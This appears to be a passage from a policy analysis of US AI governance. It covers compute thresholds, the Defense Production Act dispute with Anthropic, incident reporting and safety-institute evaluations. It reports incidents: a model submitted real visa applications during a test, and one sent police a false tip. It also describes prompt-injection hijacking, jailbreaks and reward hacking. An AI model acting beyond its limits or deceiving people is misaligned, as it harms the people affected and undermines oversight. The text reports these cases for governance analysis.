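California's SB 53 is closer to the threshold's original purpose because it mostly requires developers to provide information. A state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change the threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it. New York's legislature also used 10^26 in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, along with a test based on the cost of compute.

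These drafters were free to choose different figures, and the US Treasury chose lower ones for its limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites as another use of compute thresholds. But 10^26 is easier to defend than a new number, because a drafter can point to an earlier law and to companies that already track it. That is probably enough to explain why a rough, temporary figure lasted.

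People who want an international treaty have proposed much harsher uses of compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training any model above a set amount of compute. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and two of them would have prohibited the Llama model in the example above. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but laws that already require developers to count operations would make such a ban easier to administer.

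### When the number stops tracking the danger

A compute threshold is a proxy for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that fails because its proxy no longer serves its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points rather than winning. The system learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

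A misspecified law can cover things it should not, miss things it should cover, or do both. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. A 1992 American law on home recording was too narrow. It required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties on the machines, but excluded music copied from a computer's hard drive, so it did not apply to MP3 players.

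The closest parallel to AI thresholds is the American limit on exporting supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to raise the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then anyone could link cheap computers together and exceed whatever limit the government set, but officials kept using theoretical operations per second as the measure until 2006.

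A limit on training compute faces the same pressure from two directions. Cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above the threshold. Only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP by 2017, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counted more than 200 some seven years later. Better algorithms meanwhile let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a model can match a 10^26 model with only 10^25 is

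*t* = log 10 / log *r*

With *r* = 3, *t* is about 2.1 years. By the end of 2025, a model below the EU threshold could therefore have matched one that the 2023 order would have covered when it took effect.

A threefold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is now the low end of the estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the low end of that range and about seven months at the high end. The range is wide partly because the rate depends on which abilities researchers measure, so a lawmaker who wanted to adjust a threshold for this progress would have to choose a rate without much confidence.

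Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its aim. To keep covering the same dangerous ability, they would have to lower the threshold as the compute needed to reach that ability falls. If that compute falls threefold each year, 10^26 in October 2023 corresponds to about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, a threshold that would cover many more developers. To keep covering only the most advanced models, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. Both changes are reasonable, but a law that gives only a number does not specify which aim should take priority.

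One proposed solution is to write the law in terms of "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold might then be 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

### Distillation and compute spent at run time

A developer can also use a larger model to make a capable one that stays below the threshold. In distillation, the developer sends the larger model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, but the compute that trained the larger model does not normally count towards the smaller model's total. The EU does count the compute used to generate the answers, as synthetic data, but this is usually a small fraction of the compute that trained the larger model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed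 it, covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

Compute spent at run time, when people use a model, is a harder problem. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can do more work on each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 counted run-time compute.

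*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the two kinds together, using a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(run-time compute)

A threshold could count a tenfold increase in compute per answer the same as a tenfold increase in training compute. This would reflect a model's ability better than training compute alone, but developers would no longer know in advance whether the threshold applied to them. Compute per answer depends on what each customer later pays for, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

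### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarizes it, she called them shortsighted because they don't account for improvements at run time and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and ability. She argued that the evidence does not support such a relationship and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

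Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that the closer examination it triggers can correct its mistakes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that testing every model for dangerous abilities would be worse. Testers can run the tests only after the developer has paid for the training, different tests give different results, and a company could train a model to do badly on them. Ansari takes a similar view, considering thresholds necessary but insufficient.

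The reply works for harmless models above the threshold, which further review can exempt, but not for dangerous models below it, which get no further review. Hooker's objection is strongest for these dangerous models, and better algorithms, distillation and run-time compute all increase their number. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU threshold, which partly addresses the problem, but SB 53 provides no such power.

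The reply also depends on further review of the models that cross the threshold. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could escape the restriction by showing that its model was weaker than the best open one, but not by showing that its model was safe. A threshold is much easier to defend as a filter when crossing it leads to a test or a report than when it leads to a refusal.

### A barrier to entry

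At first, a compute threshold mainly burdens established companies, because few start-ups can afford a training run large enough to be covered. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that established companies might welcome a threshold if it put new rivals at a disadvantage.

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers runs for which compliance is a larger share of the cost. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, if a run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, it would cost about $50 million in 2026 and $3 million in 2034. A compliance cost of $1 million would add 1% to the cost of the 2024 run and about a third to the cost of the 2034 run. A law that nobody updated could then become the barrier to entry that critics fear, even though no company had asked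 for one.

Lawmakers can easily prevent this by also testing the developer's size. SB 1047 had its $100 million cost test, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would also base duties on the developer's size. The drawback of a size test is that a small company with a dangerous model may escape the main duties.

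The alternative to regulating models is to regulate how people use them, which may be no easier on small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report the argument that rules for models burden developers and leave users free, while rules for uses spare developers from licences and technical standards. Many small companies use AI models, but very few train frontier models. So far there is little sign that large developers wanted thresholds as protection. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have covered its future models and exempted most start-ups.

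### A clean bill of health for smaller models

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

There is good reason to worry that compute thresholds will miss dangerous models in biology and chemistry. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it searched for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a large language model.

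The drafters of the 2023 order had anticipated this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. The Treasury's investment rules also have a biological threshold, but the drafters of the Diffusion Rule and SB 53 kept only the one for general models. They may have dropped the biological threshold because it is difficult to verify how much of a model's training data is biological. Still, it was probably the better guide to biological risk.

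Exempting a model is different from calling it safe, and the export bureau said that models below its threshold had worrying abilities. Courts could overlook this distinction. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that judges may treat high training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. The developer of a small model could then argue that low compute made harm harder to foresee, and that the legislature had not thought such models worth regulating.

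Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, a year after his veto. His objection evidently mattered less to him when the law mainly required companies to publish information.

### A ready-made target for export control

The third fear, that a threshold would give export officials a ready-made target, came true within fifteen months of the 2023 order. But the export classification had almost no practical effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

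The government announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule but did not do so, although many accounts say it did. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule to repeal parts of it, then withdrew that rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May, the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the Commerce Department had only told its staff not to enforce it. A later official might therefore be able to revive the 10^26 classification without writing a new rule.

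A month after that decision, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign access to two named models. The department did not use the classification. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence and a law on emerging technology. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

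The classification would not have helped much, because it covered model weights. Foreign customers use a model over the internet while its weights stay in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. The Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict that kind of access. An operation count also could not have distinguished one company's models from others of similar size. Federal agencies have since moved away from compute and now use a classified test of hacking ability to designate covered frontier models.

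### The four questions

Later drafters reused the compute threshold and the way of counting compute, but not the legal authority behind them. The Diffusion Rule came from a bureau that had just worked on the reporting rule, but it relied on a 2018 export control statute. California used its own power to legislate.

The bureau already had the power to restrict exports when the 2023 order set the first compute threshold for models. It had been limiting AI chips by their performance since October 2022, and its limits on supercomputers were decades old. It could have chosen a threshold for model weights without the order. Ansari argues that the order set "an important precedent" by showing that governments could run a reporting system based on compute. That may have saved later drafters some time and argument, but *k*, the share of any harm that depends on the earlier threshold, is probably close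 to zero for the export rule. It may be higher for the state laws, whose drafters had less expertise and more reason to copy.

None of the later uses plainly defeated the original aim. The Diffusion Rule was meant to keep dangerous models away from hostile governments by harsher means, and SB 53 requires much the same information as the 2023 order did. The greater threat to the aim is that developers will reach the same abilities with less compute while the threshold stays the same, which can happen without any official decision.

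The threshold was easy to reuse because it was just a number, with no statement of its purpose. Anyone could attach a licensing requirement or a ban to 10^26 without explaining why a figure chosen for reporting was suitable. Calling the threshold interim did not prevent this, since the order set no date for it to lapse.

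## The Defense Production Act: from a reporting duty to a threat of compulsion

Later drafters copied the 10^26 figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 but not the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act (DPA). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its model Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Biden had used it to find out how developers tested their models for danger, whereas Hegseth wanted to override one developer's limits on military use. Critics of the 2023 order had warned that it would set a precedent, but Hegseth needed a different part of the DPA from the one Biden had used, and that part dates from 1950.

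### What the act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that the government could get what it needed for defense from private industry. The act has three main parts, and Title I contains two quite different powers:

| Part | What the president can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Put a government order ahead of a company's other orders | Routine defense purchases, including software |
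| Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept a contract, and control who gets goods and services and on what conditions | Rationing of aluminium and copper during the Korean War |
| Title III | Expand production through loans, subsidies and purchases | Research into synthetic fuels in the 1970s |
| Title VII | Demand information from companies, and approve industry agreements that antitrust law might forbid | Executive Order 14110's reports on AI training |

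Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that priority orders are well established, but that the other powers in Title I are much broader and mostly untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A company that defies an order faces criminal penalties.

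The act applies only to "national defense", but Congress has repeatedly widened that term. In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy work, according to Mehra (2025) in *Executive Orders on AI*. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 2001 attacks. Presidents have stretched the act further in practice. President Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Biden used it to speed up baby formula production. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favoured industries.

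### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of Biden's order set the reporting duty under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Title VII lets the president demand information he needs to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) said the duty would probably cover companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

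Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority. The act exists to secure supplies, and presidents had mostly used it to obtain physical goods in a crisis. But Biden's order demanded information without trying to produce or buy anything. It also addressed dangers that had not yet appeared and social problems, such as discrimination and lost jobs, that had no direct connection to national security.

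This objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. The order's introduction mentioned discrimination and jobs, but section 4.2 covered models that might help with weapons or hacking. The section's stated purpose was to keep safe and reliable AI available for national defense and critical infrastructure. An official who wants to know whether the military can depend on a product has a plausible reason to ask how the maker tested it. No court decided the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

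Mehra also warned that month that the order set a "problematic precedent" for using the act to regulate AI. Thirteen months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened an AI developer with the act, but he wanted the developer to remove restrictions on AI, whereas Mehra had worried about the government imposing them.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract's terms ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon originally accepted them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. That language conflicted with Anthropic's terms.

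On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, if the company refused, it could lose its contract, the Pentagon could label it a "supply chain risk", or the government could invoke the DPA and use Claude without the company's approval. Amodei refused.

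The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide what its armed forces may do, and a commander can't make plans that depend on a tool its maker might restrict. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

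Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon had signed a contract with these limits and was now trying to change it by threatening the company. "Any lawful use" also permits a great deal when Congress has set so few rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the DPA threat would never have arisen.

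He also finds it hard to reconcile the two threats, since a DPA order would imply that Claude is essential to national defense, while the label would imply that its maker is a danger to national defense. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier can be both important and unreliable, and that a buyer may try to compel such a supplier before replacing it. That reply is less convincing because the Pentagon made both threats at once.

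### Three possible demands

Hegseth did not say publicly what a DPA order would require. Its legal strength would depend mostly on whether the government was asking for something Anthropic already sold.

If the Pentagon only wanted to use the ordinary version of Claude ahead of other customers, it would almost certainly win. That would be a normal priority order, which Anthropic did not object to.

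A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is a closer question, and Rozenshtein considers it the most likely demand. The government could argue that it would be changing only the terms of sale, not the model or its weights. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, so the government would be demanding a product the company sells to nobody. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that protection. Rozenshtein quotes another legal scholar, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein considers the breadth of the allocation power a point in the government's favour.

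The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions learned in training, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them order a company to make things it does not normally make. Baker disagrees and thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. President Trump's pandemic order to General Motors to make ventilators did not really test whether the agencies are right, because the company was already preparing to make them.

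The government could also point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts have been reluctant to let officials claim vast powers from unclear statutes. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of that month, although only three justices relied on that argument. He also compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, partly because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel. But forced retraining might violate the First Amendment if courts decided that a company expresses its own values when it trains a model.

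A threat can work even if the order behind it would fail in court. Because disobeying the order would carry criminal penalties, Anthropic would probably have had to comply while it asked a judge for an emergency block. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get their way just by having a power available. The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but a smaller company might have given in.

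### How Biden's precedent "cuts both ways"

Rozenshtein writes that Biden's use of the DPA "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The company would find it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, since a president had already applied it to AI developers. But Biden had used it only to gather information. Anthropic could accept that a president may ask how a company trained its model and still deny that he may take the model on his own terms. Rozenshtein calls the move to Title I "an enormous escalation".

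This probably helped Hegseth only a little. Title I covers "materials, services, and facilities", and the government was already using it to buy software. A lawyer arguing that an AI model falls outside that phrase would have had a difficult case even if Biden had never signed the order. Baker had also proposed using the act for AI in CSET's 2021 paper *A DPA for the 21st Century*. He thought the allocation power might be more appropriate in an emergency, but he clearly believed the act applied.

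The reaction to Biden's order may even have helped Anthropic. Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, and Anthropic could have quoted their arguments in court, since those arguments apply much more strongly to compulsion.

### The supply chain label

The Pentagon carried out its other threat. President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk at the end of February, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on two statutes, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology industry association that opposes the outcome. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each statute in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

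On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under a defense procurement statute was unconstitutional retaliation. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She found that the officials had no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model.

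The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The designation rested on a 2018 act on federal supply chain security, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for acting did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

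Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act was aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Nearby words in the act, such as "sabotage," support her reading. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. As with "every" in the Sherman Act, a broad word let officials apply a law to people its supporters had not been worried about.

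This is a clearer case of conversion than the DPA threat, but the law that officials converted had nothing to do with AI governance. Anthropic's safety practice did play a part, because the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. A developer that restricts its model for safety reasons may therefore give a hostile official an argument for excluding it.

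Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, but the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

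### After September 2026

By February 2026 Congress had extended the DPA only through September of that year, but the administration evidently considers it still in force. On 22 October President Trump invoked it to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported the same day on DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. An agency can sometimes spend money after a law expires, but the president can't newly invoke a law that has expired. Title I and the financial powers in Title III expire on the same date, so if the president can still use the act for oil, he can presumably still use it to compel an AI developer.

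Congress may have renewed the act in a temporary funding bill. In September, it used one to extend another security law, which covers sharing information about cyberattacks, until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Even a lapse in the DPA might not have protected AI developers for long. After it expired in September 1990, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions during the Gulf War.

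### A reporting mandate without a statute

In October 2026 the White House again demanded reports from AI developers. Anthropic had told the government about several incidents in which its models acted on real systems during tests. In one, a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a visa form found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 applications, none of which the department processed. In July an Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not detect this until late September.

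On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, said that all developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Their full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls this duty "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". It mentions no statute, penalty or means of enforcement.

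The task force did refer to a memorandum of understanding with developers. This was apparently the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A voluntary accord is a weak basis for a mandate, and it cannot bind companies that did not sign it.

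Officials did little in the following week to give the mandate a firmer basis. The task force met on 15 October without discussing any new laws or rules, though it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting system. The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance on incidents during training and testing. Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications seem to fit this definition.

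The administration did not cite Title VII of the DPA, although it was an obvious choice because Biden had used it to impose a similar duty. One reason may be that citing it would have meant adopting a reading of the act that Republicans had attacked. For now, the clearest legal duties to report such incidents come from state laws such as California's SB 53.

Companies may comply with the mandate anyway. By October the government had excluded Anthropic from defense work and had separately ordered it in June to cut off foreign access to two models. A developer that saw this has good reason to treat a White House demand as binding, even if its lawyers disagree.

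The mandate's weak legal basis also matters to companies that want to cooperate, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid incident report against them, as Hoefer notes. Congress could protect such reports by statute. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has so far urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. Private plaintiffs, however, would not have to follow that advice.

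### The four questions

Hegseth's threat relied on a power from 1950. The 2023 order added little beyond a better answer to the claim that the DPA does not cover AI. The supply chain label did not draw on the order at all. The reporting mandate revived the idea of federal reporting, but its stated basis was the September accord, not Title VII.

The government would clearly have had the power to threaten Anthropic without Executive Order 14110, since neither signing nor revoking the order changed Title I. For the threat, therefore, *k* (the share of the harm that depends on the earlier instrument) is probably close to zero. It could be higher in a future lawsuit over a Title I order, where Biden's order might win the government some judges' votes, as President Nixon's import surcharge did in the tariff case.

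The threat worked against the aim of the 2023 order, which was to make sure developers tested and protected dangerous models, because retraining Claude to remove its restrictions would have weakened a safeguard. Hegseth could fairly say that he was serving the aim of the 1950 act, which was to supply the military. The reporting mandate does serve the 2023 order's aim, and it does so by harsher means than the voluntary accord it cites.

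The order's drafters could have done little to prevent the threat, because Title I already contained the discretion Hegseth needed. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, jokes that a truly socialist president would do well to read the DPA carefully. Congress could have narrowed that discretion, and it has regular opportunities to do so when the act comes up for renewal. The accord was easier to turn into a supposed obligation because no statute specified what the companies owed under it or who could enforce it.

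## Safety institutes under new missions

No statute defined companies' obligations under the September accord or the job of the US safety institute. The Commerce Department created the institute by announcement in 2023, so a later commerce secretary could give it a new mission by announcement too. Its staff still test AI models for dangerous abilities, but the public has learned very little about the results since the middle of 2026.

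### Three names and two missions

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) began in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The mission therefore changed in 2025, and the second renaming changed little besides the terminology.

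| Area | AISI, from 2023 | CAISI and CAISSI, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Emerging risks and known impacts of AI | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing, and marking AI-generated content | Voluntary security standards, and US "dominance" of international ones |
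| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Rate adversaries' systems, track who adopts them, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign governments | Research with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Testing and voluntary agreements remained after both changes. Authentication of AI-generated content disappeared from the list, and so did the word "safety". The examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of human control, but that list is open-ended. The center's research blog has also covered how AI agents cheat on tests.

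The new tasks create a conflict of interest. The center is supposed to discourage foreign governments from regulating American models, but if its testers find a serious flaw in one, they give those governments a reason to regulate it. The center's parent agency, NIST, has long combined neutral measurement with promoting American industry, so a defender could argue that this conflict is normal. But most of what NIST measures is less politically sensitive than whether an American company's best product can help someone build a weapon.

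### The British institute's narrower change

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images.

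The new mission narrowed the institute's work on harms to society but kept its other evaluation subjects, including loss of human control. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, still included how to control advanced systems and how to make them pursue the aims their developers intend. That July, the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on making systems pursue those aims. The change therefore had little effect on researchers worried about catastrophic risks, but it left those who study discrimination without an official partner.

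*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the British rebranding and CAISI's mandate as part of the same turn towards national security. It adds that private evaluators have started to shift their work in that direction too. The two governments adopted similar language, but Britain did not ask its institute to promote British products or oppose other countries' rules. Britain also had few leading models to promote, since American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them.

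### How the center tested Chinese models

CAISI soon acted on its new mission, publishing an evaluation in September 2025 of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its testers tried to hijack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American models. The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

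The same evaluation compared the models' prices and counted how often each repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The center evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026. It next evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the methods in detail. The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. They used the settings Z.ai recommended, including a prompt for mathematics that raised scores by 5 to 10%, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that their setup worked.

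Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
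| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024: solve competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science and mathematics but was far behind on hacking and programming. One reason is that every model scored above 90% on the older science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap. Another is that PortBench, the center's programming test, is private, so no developer could have trained a model on its answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

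To compare models tested at different times, the center put all the results on a single scale. An increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so for a lead of *d* points

odds ratio = 10^(*d*/400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are 1. A model 100 points ahead has odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and would solve about 64% of them. On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

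The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which the testers gave it without saying anything malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although the testers measured only compliance and level of detail, not accuracy. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model because whoever runs it can remove them. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it.

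### Safety work or trade policy

Open-weight models are a natural subject for safety institutes because nobody can recall them after release, and criminals can run them where no company will notice. Security researchers were already worried about GLM-5.2, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported within days of its release that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. The center's tests showed that its hacking ability was real but clearly below that of the other two models, which is useful information for a company deciding how urgently to improve its defenses.

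The evaluations also served American business. The center's mission includes assessing "the state of international SI competition", and the GLM-5.2 assessment gives Z.ai's revenue and the tenfold rise in its market value since January, neither of which shows whether the model is dangerous. The price comparison and the count of party narratives in 2025 went further. Lutnick had complained about censorship in June, and by September his staff were scoring models on political content. A buyer might reasonably want to know that a foreign government's propaganda affects a product, but once testers have a method for scoring political narratives, a later official could ask them to apply it to American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on political narratives.

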